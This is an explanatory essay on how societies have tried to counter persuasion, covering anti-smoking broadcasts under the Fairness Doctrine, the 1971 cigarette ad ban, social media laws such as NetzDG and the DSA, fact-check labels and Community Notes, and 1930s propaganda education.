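Rules against false claims did little to curb cigarette advertising, because a commercial could make smoking attractive without stating anything false. As early as 1929, the government's radio regulator considered a petition that accused broadcasters of trying to turn 20 million adolescents into "confirmed cigarette addicts." Its lawyer replied that the regulator could hold the advertisements against stations when their licenses came up for renewal, but cigarette companies still became major sponsors of radio and then television.

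In 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The next year Congress required a warning on cigarette packs, but not in commercials. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, a young lawyer named John Banzhaf wrote to the New York station WCBS-TV on December 1, 1966, to ask for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He argued that the commercials took one side of a public controversy by presenting smoking as manly and part of a full life, so the Fairness Doctrine required the station to air the other side.

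The FCC agreed in June 1967, and in September it rejected appeals from the networks, the tobacco industry and dozens of stations. They had argued that a commercial for a legal product expressed no opinion that needed an answer if it didn't mention health. *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967), the September decision, required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give "a significant amount of time" to the health risks and let them decide how. Banzhaf had wanted roughly equal time. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in November 1968, as the FCC noted when it proposed banning the commercials.

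Health charities and the Public Health Service supplied the anti-smoking messages. The three major networks broadcast 1,300 of them in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. By then the airtime was worth $75 million a year, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. Stations did not have to give the tobacco industry time to reply, as the Fourth Circuit confirmed in *Larus & Brother Co., Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1971).

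The best evidence on whether the antismoking messages worked comes from *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981). The paper used a national health survey that asked Americans aged 12 to 17 about smoking without their parents present. The survey ran from March 1966 to March 1970, with 1,814 usable interviews from before the messages began in July 1967 and 3,494 from afterward.

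After adjusting for cigarette prices, family background and other characteristics, Lewit and colleagues estimated that the share of teenagers who smoked was 3.0 percentage points lower in the period with messages. When they estimated a separate effect for each year, the share was 5.2 points lower in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third, but the last two figures were not statistically significant. The messages had little or no measurable effect on the total number of cigarettes teenagers smoked.

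About 12.4 percent of the teenagers interviewed in the later period smoked. The 3-point estimate implies that about 15.4 percent would have smoked without the messages. If nearly every teenager saw the messages, the persuasion rate was about 20 percent (3.0 divided by 15.4), and it was higher if fewer saw them.

Interviewers surveyed different places in different years, and the sample was designed to represent the country over the whole period, not in each year. Some of the apparent decline could therefore reflect differences between those places, although Lewit and colleagues adjusted for region and community size. They also could not separate the effect of the messages from that of other changes in public opinion about smoking.

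Comparing teenagers by how much television they watched helps somewhat with both problems. Before July 1967, each additional daily hour of television was associated with a 1.1-percentage-point higher chance of smoking, compared with 0.3 points afterward. A general turn against smoking would have affected teenagers who watched little television as well as those who watched a lot, so the smaller gap suggests that the broadcasts themselves had an effect.

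Estimates for the whole population also suggest that anti-smoking messages reduced smoking, but they vary more. Temple University's *Tobacco industry vs. anti-smoking ads* (2008) cites a 1972 calculation that the messages cut smoking by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while cigarette advertising raised it by 95. But economists at the FTC argued in 1979 that the decline was a delayed response to the Surgeon General's report. The report and the messages gave the public much the same information only a few years apart, so their effects are hard to separate using national sales figures.

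### The 1971 broadcast ban

After the 1967 ruling, every cigarette commercial added to the airtime that stations owed the industry's critics. The commercials mostly took customers from rival companies, so a company that stopped advertising alone risked losing market share. In 1969 the companies offered to leave radio and television together and asked for an antitrust exemption to do so. Congress instead banned cigarette commercials from the air after January 1, 1971. It also delayed FTC action against other cigarette advertising and stopped the states from imposing stricter rules.

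Once the commercials disappeared, stations no longer had to broadcast replies. Anti-smoking messages fell almost 80 percent from their 1969 level, and many of the rest ran at times when few young people were watching. Cigarette companies moved much of their spending to newspapers and magazines, which had no duty to present the other side.

The move to print may also have affected the news, since magazines now had more advertising money to lose if they published articles on lung cancer. Kenneth Warner and Linda Goldenhar found that magazines that gained cigarette advertising after the ban reduced their coverage of smoking and health by 65 percent. The advertisers may not have caused all of this decline, because some was likely anyway as the Surgeon General's report became old news.

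Six radio companies challenged the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, and in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld it by two votes to one. The majority said the stations could still say whatever they liked about smoking and had lost only the income from airing other companies' advertisements. Judge J. Skelly Wright, dissenting, called the ban "a dramatic legislative coup for the tobacco industry" and argued that Congress could require warnings or time for replies but could not end the debate about smoking.

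Wright's argument about free speech is stronger than his evidence about smoking. Americans smoked 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967, 528.9 billion in 1969 and 536.4 billion in 1970. He blamed the increase in 1970 on the loss of anti-smoking messages, but he misdated the end of cigarette commercials to January 1970, a year too early. The networks were still broadcasting more than a thousand anti-smoking messages a year when consumption rose.

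Lewit and colleagues disagreed with the claim that the ban backfired. They predicted that it would reduce teenage smoking by a further 0.6 percentage points, because it removed the commercials as well as most of the replies. The rate instead rose by 0.4 points between 1970 and 1974. They attributed the difference to inflation, which had made cigarettes about 6 percent cheaper in real terms, enough to raise teenage smoking by one point. The two effects add up to exactly the observed rise, but their individual predictions for the ban varied so much that the match may be partly luck.

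Removing advertisements may do less than answering them because advertising has diminishing returns, as Saffer (2003) explains in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*. Cigarette companies advertised so heavily that the last million dollars of commercials probably persuaded few additional people to smoke, and a partial ban let them spend the money elsewhere. Anti-smoking groups had far less airtime, so each extra message could still reach people who had rarely or never heard the argument. The 1971 law removed some cigarette commercials but also sacrificed some anti-smoking messages, which were more productive.

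### Complete bans and later campaigns

If companies can get around a ban by moving to other media, a ban that covers all media should work better. Saffer and Chaloupka tested this in *Tobacco Advertising* (1999), using data from 22 rich countries over about 20 years. They estimated that a comprehensive set of bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3 percent, while a limited set had little or no effect. They also calculated that tobacco use would fall by about 2 percent if $1.5 billion were spent on public education over five years, the amount American tobacco companies had agreed to fund in a legal settlement. Counter-speech is therefore not always more effective than a ban, although the comparison depends on how much a government spends on it.

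More recent evidence supports bans but is less clear about how broad they have to be. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence, initiation* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 16 studies. Bans were associated with 20 percent lower odds of smoking, equivalent to a fall in the smoking rate from, for example, 25 percent to about 21 percent. They were also associated with a 37 percent lower risk of starting to smoke, but not with quitting.

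According to the BMJ Group, most of those studies covered only partial bans, which Saffer and Chaloupka had found nearly useless. This may be because a partial ban discourages teenagers from starting without much affecting total sales, since adults buy most cigarettes. But most of the studies were also observational, without a direct comparison group. Governments that restrict advertising often raise tobacco taxes too, so taxes may explain some of the difference. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* found less smoking in countries with stronger advertising bans, but it has the same problem.

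Counter-speech has been studied more often. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 476 studies of tobacco policy. Anti-smoking campaigns were associated with 14 percent lower odds of smoking and 17 percent higher odds of quitting. Higher taxes had similar effects. Who sponsors the campaign may also matter. Saffer reports that American teenagers who saw more of the states' anti-smoking advertisements were less likely to smoke, but those who saw more of the tobacco industry's anti-smoking advertisements were not.

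It therefore seems that a complete ban mainly keeps people from starting to smoke, while a well-funded anti-smoking campaign also helps smokers quit. A government can use both, but the United States largely failed to do so in 1971. A ban restricts free speech more, because it stops companies from making even true statements about a legal product. As of the 2025 review, only 17 of the 182 parties to the international tobacco treaty had banned every form of promotion it lists.

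### The four dates for advertising

The dates for cigarettes refer to television, which had become the most important medium for cigarette advertising by the 1960s. As with radio, the reach date is when a third of households had a set.

| Date | False claims | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach date | About 1880, when advertising supplies 44 percent of newspaper and magazine income | About 1952, when a third of US households own a television |
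| Alarm date | 1905, *Collier's* series on patent medicines | 1964, Surgeon General's report |
| Response date | 1912, first state truth-in-advertising law | 1967, FCC ruling on free airtime |
| Effect date | 1914–1929, on indirect evidence | 1967–1968, first year of anti-smoking messages |

The adaptation lag for false claims is about 35 to 50 years. This estimate relies on Hansen and Law's finding that advertisers spent more once the states had laws against false advertising. If those early laws didn't work, the response dates from the substantiation program of the 1970s, and the lag is about 90 years. The 1906 drug act doesn't count as the response because it didn't cover advertisements, and the Post Office's earlier prosecutions don't count because they covered only the most blatant cases.

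For cigarettes, the lag is about 15 years, or nearly 40 if counted from around 1930, when radio reached a third of homes. The first measured effect came only three or four years after the Surgeon General's report. Counting the 1929 petition as the alarm would move that date 35 years earlier, but a single complaint does not show widespread alarm, and researchers did not publish strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer until 1950.

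## What defenses has social media met in its first two decades?

A television station chose every commercial it aired, so regulators knew whom to hold responsible. Social media companies let anyone publish and usually examine a post only after it has appeared. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users write and leaves them free to remove what they find objectionable. A few companies carry most of the traffic, so they could control much of what spreads, but they would have to check billions of posts.

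Facebook launched in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter, now called X, in 2006. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who used social networks rose from 7 percent in 2005 to 65 percent in 2015, passing a third around 2009.

Alarm about social media began in Germany with hate speech, as more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, and in the United States with the 2016 presidential election. BuzzFeed News calculated that in the last three months of the campaign, the 20 most popular false election stories on Facebook drew more shares, reactions and comments than the 20 most popular stories from major news sites. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the notion that false news had influenced the election "a pretty crazy idea". A year later, the company told Congress that posts from a Russian propaganda organization might have reached 126 million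 Americans. These figures measure attention rather than effects on votes, but companies and governments began to act on them.

### Germany's NetzDG

Four laws have received the most attention, and each took a different approach.

| Law | Passed | Main duties enforceable | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | 2017 | January 2018 | July 2019 |
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | December 2025 |
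| Britain's Online Safety Act | October 2023 | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Australia's minimum age for accounts | November 2024 | December 2025 | None reported by October 2026 |

Social media companies had their own rules against hate speech before Germany drafted its law, the NetzDG. YouTube had prohibited hate speech since at least 2006, Facebook since at least 2012 and Twitter since 2015, according to Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*. In August 2015 the justice minister, Heiko Maas, demanded that the companies also enforce Germany's existing laws against hate speech. He judged their response inadequate and introduced a first draft of the NetzDG in March 2017.

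Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms with more than two million German users 24 hours to delete a "manifestly unlawful" post after a complaint, and seven days to decide on less obvious cases. Companies that systematically failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million. The law set no fine for deleting lawful posts, so critics worried that platforms would delete whatever looked risky.

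Germany's Federal Office of Justice issued the first fine under NetzDG, €2 million, to Facebook for underreporting complaints. The Library of Congress' *Facebook Found in Violation of "Anti-Fake News" Law* (2019) explains that Facebook counted only 886 complaints in its first report, while Twitter counted 265,000 and Google 215,000 for YouTube. Facebook had put its NetzDG form in its Help Center, where few people found it, and left out complaints that users made through the ordinary reporting button. The office had expected 25,000 notifications a year about posts that platforms failed to delete, and 500 fine proceedings, but it received only 704 notifications in the first year. In 2022 it issued fines totaling €5.125 million to the messaging service Telegram, but a Bonn court overturned them because the office had sent them to the wrong company. That ruling was still open to appeal when heise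 online's *Wrong recipient* appeared.

A law with few penalties can still change behavior if companies take the threat seriously. Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected every tweet containing the German word for "refugee" and used software to score how offensive people would find each one. They compared users who had been posting toxic tweets with users who had not, before and after the law made fines possible. Toxicity fell by 19 percent among the quarter of users who had been the most toxic, and by about 5 percent among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Some of the larger drop may be a statistical artifact, because people selected for unusually toxic posts tend to score lower later even without a law. The 5 percent figure is more reliable because those users were selected by the party they followed, not by what they had written.

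The economists also looked at attacks on refugees, making this one of the few studies of any media law to measure harm directly. After the law, anti-refugee incidents fell 1 percent more in towns where the number of AfD Facebook followers per resident was one standard deviation higher. Before the law, towns with many and few AfD followers had shown similar trends. In a second test, the economists compared Germany with a benchmark built from the records of 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. This estimate is weaker because anything else that changed in Germany at the same time could have contributed.

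The reduction was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, and the study found no improvement in social media users' attitudes toward refugees. The NetzDG therefore seems to have made violence harder to organize without making hostile messages less convincing. It still counts as a defense because it protected possible victims.

In *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* (2018), ISD, a research group that studies extremism, found fewer explicitly racist posts after the law took effect. But posts in coordinated far-right campaigns rose from about 90,000 to 300,000 a month. The far right may have learned to write posts that stayed within the law. The comparison covers only a few months, however, and has no control group.

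Any harm to legitimate speech is harder to establish. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that users talked more about censorship or withdrew from controversial subjects, and the platforms covered by the law gained about 8 percent more users than they otherwise would have. But neither result shows how many lawful posts the companies deleted. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* notes that Germany's official evaluation in 2020 could not answer that question because the government lacked the data to judge the companies' decisions.

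### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has since replaced most of the NetzDG. It puts less weight on deadlines for individual posts and more on how a platform is run. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry and give researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

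The Commission designated X as one of these large platforms in April 2023, and the stricter duties applied to it from that August, but the Commission took until December 5, 2025, to fine it €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X partly because the blue checkmark it sold misled people about who was behind an account and exposed them to impersonation scams, and because its advertising archive was unreliable. X had also obstructed researchers. The fine did not concern any opinion or false story that users posted.

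The next two fines were larger but had even less to do with persuasion. The Commission fined the online retailer Temu €200 million and then AliExpress €550 million, which Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, attributes to unsafe and counterfeit goods. Less than a seventh of the €870 million in these three fines fell on a social network.

Cases more directly about persuasion are still open. In July 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. That November it told TikTok to change how its feed works, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). On December 3 it turned to fraudulent advertising, a problem much older than social media. The Commission's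 *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that users saw billions of times. Many used faked images of public figures who seemed to have profited from an investment. Meta, which owns both platforms, had reported on its own risks four times, and this risk had remained largely unchanged throughout.

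One weakness of the law is that platforms assess themselves, so a company can leave out its most dangerous service. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual reports X had published and found that none discussed Grok, the chatbot built into X, which users had prompted to generate at least 23,000 sexual images of children. One report rated the spread of such material on X as a low risk.

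None of this enforcement shows whether Europeans now see fewer scams or less propaganda. The act took effect in all member states at once, so researchers cannot compare early adopters with late ones. The same problem makes the Fairness Doctrine hard to judge. There is at least some evidence that the fine on X changed its conduct. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan to correct the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

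### Britain's and Australia's laws

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. An earlier draft also covered legal material harmful to adults, but the government dropped that part in 2022 after objections that it would restrict free speech. As a result, most false but lawful claims fall outside the act.

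Ofcom's first fine under Britain's Online Safety Act was £20,000, for the message board 4chan. By October 6, 2026, it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, about 2 percent of the total. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that most of the early cases involved small foreign services with no British assets to seize (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that keeps breaking the rules, but not solely because the service hasn't paid a fine.

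Some services have complied anyway. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, though the site had introduced age checks by then. X agreed to report every quarter on how it handles complaints about hate and terrorist material, and delivered the first report in October, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). X's report is more relevant to persuasion than the age checks are, but it covers how the company handled complaints, not how much propaganda its users still saw.

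Australia's law is simpler. Since December 10, 2025, it has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from holding an account. A child without an account sees less persuasion of every kind, honest or not, so the law restricts much legitimate speech to prevent an unknown amount of harm. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it limits political communication.

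Research on the effects began almost immediately, and eSafety, the regulator, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. By March 2026 the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. But FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media, and that most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before. Parents also knew less than before about what their children were doing online.

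A smaller study in *The BMJ* had a better comparison group. According to Switzer, researchers surveyed 408 adolescents just before the law took effect and again three months later, and compared those just under the age limit with those just over it. More than 85 percent of under-16s were still on the restricted platforms. Central FM reports that daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose by 9 percent among those over 16. Campaigners took the findings as proof that the law had failed. The fall among 14- and 15-year-olds looks more encouraging next to the rise in the older group, but each age group was small, so some of the difference could be chance.

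The government, meanwhile, could point to more than 5 million deleted accounts (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026), though deleting an account achieves little if its owner opens another. In June 2026 ministers announced they would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million (US$69 million). By October they were preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

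### Fact-check labels and removed accounts

The platforms' own measures came sooner than most of the laws. In December 2016, five weeks after the American election, Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers. When they rated a story false, Facebook attached a warning and showed the story to fewer people.

Warning labels on false posts work in experiments. The psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments in which a total of 14,133 participants judged true and false posts with or without labels. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28 percent and willingness to share them by 25 percent. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, labels still reduced belief by 13 percent. Most of the false posts in these experiments had labels, but on a real platform, fact-checkers reach only a fraction of what people post. Other experiments have found that readers trust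 an unlabeled false story slightly more when they see labels on others.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, who tracked 569 websites known for false stories from January 2015 to July 2018. Users' interactions with those sites rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook but kept rising on Twitter, which had no comparable program. Interactions with ordinary news sites followed similar trends on both platforms, so a general loss of interest in news on Facebook doesn't explain the difference. The fall may partly reflect false stories moving to new websites that were not on the list, and Facebook made several changes in those years, so it cannot all be attributed to the labels.

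Platforms also remove networks of accounts whose owners hide who they are and work together to promote a message. Meta took down more than 200 such networks between 2017 and the end of 2022. That count would rise if Meta got better at finding propaganda, but also if there were more of it to find.

Better evidence comes from Twitter's suspension of about 70,000 accounts after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Many of the accounts had promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. Researchers found that less misinformation circulated afterward, including among users who had followed the suspended accounts but were not suspended themselves. They could not determine how much of the decline the suspensions caused, because the attack itself changed what people were willing to post. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite a similar result for the removal of Donald Trump's account, after which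 his followers' posts became less toxic but they also used Twitter less. That drop in use gives a company that sells advertising a reason to hesitate before removing such accounts.

Removal can also suppress true or reasonable claims when a company acts with more confidence than its evidence justifies. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. It reversed the decision within two days, and its former executives later called the block a mistake. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made until May 2021, when it decided the question was open.

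### How Community Notes works

Twitter tested Community Notes, an alternative to professional fact-checkers, in January 2021 and began showing the notes to all American users on October 6, 2022. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The system selects notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide what counts as misleading.

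Nobody has to state their politics. The software infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and it predicts how a given person will rate a given note as

rating = μ + u + n + v × s

Here μ is the average rating across the whole system, and u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is v, which might be near +1 for one political side and −1 for the other, and s is how much the note appeals to one side over the other. The note's helpfulness after removing partisan appeal is n. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and X generally shows a note if n is at least 0.4.

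Suppose that μ + u is 0.4 for everyone. One note gets 200 ratings, 180 of them from one side, where everybody finds it helpful, and 20 from the other side, where nobody does. It has 90 percent approval. But to fit a rating of 1 on one side and 0 on the other, n has to be 0.1 and s has to be 0.5, so the note stays hidden. A second note has only 85 percent approval, but it has that on both sides. Its s is zero and its n is 0.45, so X shows it. (The real system also penalizes extreme values and applies further checks.)

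The notes that pass are usually sound. Medical professionals judged 98 percent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and notes agree with professional fact-checkers far more often than they disagree, according to a review of earlier research in *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

But most proposed notes are never published. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 11.5 percent are, and that the most active tenth of contributors write 58 percent of notes. *Needs More Ratings* reports that readers never see a note on 91 percent of posts for which at least one was proposed. Partisanship is one reason notes go unpublished. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) describes evidence that contributors tend to rate notes by the other side as unhelpful, so agreement is likely hardest to reach on the political claims that divide people most.

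Notes are also slow. In a sample of 30,000 notes about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note typically took 10.4 hours to be proposed, and voting took another 7.2 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an average of about 24 hours before a note was visible. Corrections in replies come much faster. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4 percent of 1,841 misleading posts had a reply correcting them before anyone had written a note. But those posts averaged about 1,200 direct replies, so a reader could easily miss the correction.

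In the company's own randomized tests during the pilot, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost a misleading post. But by the time a note becomes visible, a post has usually received about 80 percent of the engagement it will ever get. A 30 percent reduction in the remaining 20 percent removes 6 percent of the total. If only 9 percent of posts with a proposed note ever show one, the reduction across all such posts is about half of 1 percent. This is a rough estimate from separate studies, and it would be too low if the most popular posts get their notes sooner. It fits the finding, also cited in *Needs More Ratings*, that the gradual introduction of the program produced only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

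A public correction might also make people more careful next time. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested this by comparing people whose posts received a visible note with people whose posts had only a proposed note. Over the 20 months studied, the corrected users did not go on to make detectably fewer misleading posts.

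Since July 2025, X has let outside developers use AI to write notes. This should shorten the wait for a first draft, but 88 percent of notes in the health sample never received enough ratings for a verdict, and more drafts would leave fewer raters for each note.

### How the platforms withdrew their defenses

Companies can drop self-regulation as quickly as they introduced it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut its moderation staff and, within a month, stopped enforcing its policy against false claims about COVID-19. In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 American election.

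The largest reversal came on January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to the presidency. Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The program stopped in April. Meta replaced it with its own version of Community Notes, built at first on software X had published, and kept professional fact-checking in other countries for the time being.

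Zuckerberg was right that trust was a problem, since many conservatives saw the fact-checkers as partisan. But fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, and the users who write community notes mostly reach the same verdicts as professionals. Meta could have used both systems, but it replaced fact-checking, which had good experimental evidence behind it, with notes, which are more widely accepted but appear too late to affect most of a post's audience.

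It has also become harder to find out which defenses work. Until 2023, Twitter gave academics free access to its archive, the source of the refugee tweets in the NetzDG study. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and offered a replacement to a narrower group. The EU has tried to reverse this trend by law. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X's obstacles to data access had undermined research on several risks, and that the Commission gave the company 90 working days to remove them.

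Opponents now attack these defenses mainly on free speech grounds. In 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed are protected expression, which makes it difficult for an American government to require or forbid moderation. The Trump administration regards European rules as censorship of Americans. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's lawsuit against its EU fine. The Commission replied that Europe had a "sovereign right" to make such laws.

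The charge of censorship fits some of these laws better than others. A law like the NetzDG, which punishes companies only for deleting too little, gives them a reason to suppress lawful speech. Banning the sale of misleading checkmarks or requiring an archive of advertisements does not remove any opinions.

### The four dates for social media

Hate speech in Germany and false news in the United States are dated separately. As with radio and television, the reach date for social media is when about a third of the public used it.

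| Date | Hate speech in Germany | False news in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reach date | About 2011 | About 2009 |
| Alarm date | 2015, Maas's demand to the platforms | 2016, presidential election |
| Response date | 2017, NetzDG | December 2016, Facebook's fact-checking program |
| Effect date | 2018, mainly on the evidence of one study | Not established |

The German adaptation lag is about seven years. It would be shorter if the platforms' own earlier bans on hate speech counted as the response, but there is no comparable evidence that those bans reduced attacks. The German law's measured effect was small, and the law has since been mostly replaced by the DSA, whose effect on hate crimes is unknown.

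The best candidate for an American effect date is 2017, when interactions with false news sites began to fall on Facebook, which would make the lag about eight years. But the decline was limited to one platform, and nobody has shown that it led Americans as a whole to believe fewer false stories. If no effect date is set, the lag is at least 17 years and still growing.

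## Does teaching people to recognize persuasion protect them?

Fact-check labels and community notes help readers only when they appear beside the misleading post. Education could work more widely, because someone who has learned to spot a trick can use that skill on any medium, including those no regulator controls. Teachers have tried this since the 1930s, and researchers have tested it for nearly as long.

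### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

Clyde Miller, who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, had a personal reason to study propaganda. As a reporter in 1918, he covered an antiwar speech by the socialist leader Eugene Debs, pressed prosecutors to charge Debs, and testified at the trial. Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison. According to Schiffrin's *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (2022), Miller later decided that wartime propaganda had fooled him. In 1937 Edward Filene, a department store owner, gave Miller $10,000 to start the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in New York. Early board members included the historian Charles Beard and the psychologist Hadley Cantril.

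In its first bulletin, the Institute named three ways to deal with propaganda (suppress it, answer it or analyze it) and chose analysis. Its second bulletin, in November 1937, listed seven devices that propagandists use. The list was unsigned, but Sproule (2001) shows in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* that Miller wrote it. Name calling attaches an ugly label to an idea so that people reject it without looking at the evidence. Transfer borrows the prestige of something the audience respects, such as a flag or a church. Card stacking means choosing, exaggerating and leaving out facts to favor one side. The other four devices are glittering generalities, testimonial, plain folks and bandwagon.

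The list was easy to teach, and it spread quickly. In its first collected volume, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) reported that more than 400 high schools, colleges and universities had taken part in a trial study program. It later estimated that a million schoolchildren were using its methods, in a country of about 130 million people. Students at a high school in the Bronx put on a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices." After a magazine published a student's letter defending Hitler, Helen Davis, an English teacher at another New York school, had her class check the letter for factual errors and write replies to the magazine.

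The few tests of the method were discouraging. Wayland Osborn concluded from a 1939 classroom experiment that students could be knowledgeable and intelligent and still be "highly susceptible to propaganda influences." According to *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016), a 1942 yearbook for social studies teachers cited his work and concluded that lessons on propagandists' techniques had not made students less susceptible. Sproule adds that in later experiments, too, teaching the seven devices did not reliably keep propaganda from changing attitudes.

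One likely reason is that the devices describe the form of a message and not its accuracy. Calling a politician a liar is name calling whether or not he lied, so a student who has identified the device still has to find out whether the charge is true.

The Institute stopped publishing in January 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the Second World War. In its farewell issue, it explained that opponents of the war effort could misuse impartial analysis of propaganda. Miller objected to this explanation. In a letter quoted in Bauer's *Glittering Generalities* (2024), he wrote that subscribers were not renewing and the money had run out. Both accounts are probably true, since many liberals who had supported the Institute in 1937 wanted to rally the public against Hitler by 1941. One former president resigned from the board because he had become a partisan of Roosevelt's foreign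 policy. A congressional committee hunting for communists was also investigating the Institute. It formally ended in 1950, according to SNAC's archive record *Institute for Propaganda Analysis*.

### The charge of cynicism

The columnist Max Lerner complained that the Institute had turned Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives." He thought that by analyzing British propaganda as well as German, it encouraged a "universal skepticism" that left people unable to act against the Nazis. Some teachers had a similar complaint. Hobbs and McGee, in *Teaching about Propaganda*, quote an educator who reported in 1939 that those who had used the lessons most often objected that students became "cynical and 'smarty.'" Another wondered whether students were simply learning to trust no newspaper, commentator or politician.

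Miller replied that perhaps two students in 50 became cynical for a time, while the great majority came to value democracy more. But he agreed with part of the criticism, writing in 1941 that "merely to detect propaganda and go no further may be worse than useless." In its fuller materials, the Institute asked students to trace where their own opinions came from, to look for facts before reaching a conclusion, and to decide whether a propagandist's purpose was good for society. But the seven devices were much easier to memorize for a test, and many classes may never have gone beyond them.

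Miller's figure of two in 50 was a rough estimate, not an experimental result, so it cannot settle the argument. His wider reply, that students should separate good propaganda from bad, requires somebody to supply the standard. The Institute used "democratic principles," which Bauer argues it defined to match its own progressive politics. Filene had told Miller privately that he wanted real propaganda against business pressure groups, not a "scientific" movement. Conservative parents therefore had some reason to suspect that the lessons were not neutral.

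After 1942 most schools taught students to connect premises to conclusions in hypothetical or nonpolitical examples. This was safer for teachers, but it gave students less practice with the speeches and advertisements they encountered.

### What audiences learn without a teacher

People also learn about persuasion from experience. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term persuasion knowledge for people's beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to handle them. They argued that an action changes its meaning once the audience recognizes it as a tactic. A shopper may be less pleased by a salesperson's compliment after remembering that the salesperson earns a commission. Because each generation grows up with different advertising, a tactic that worked on parents can lose its effect on their children.

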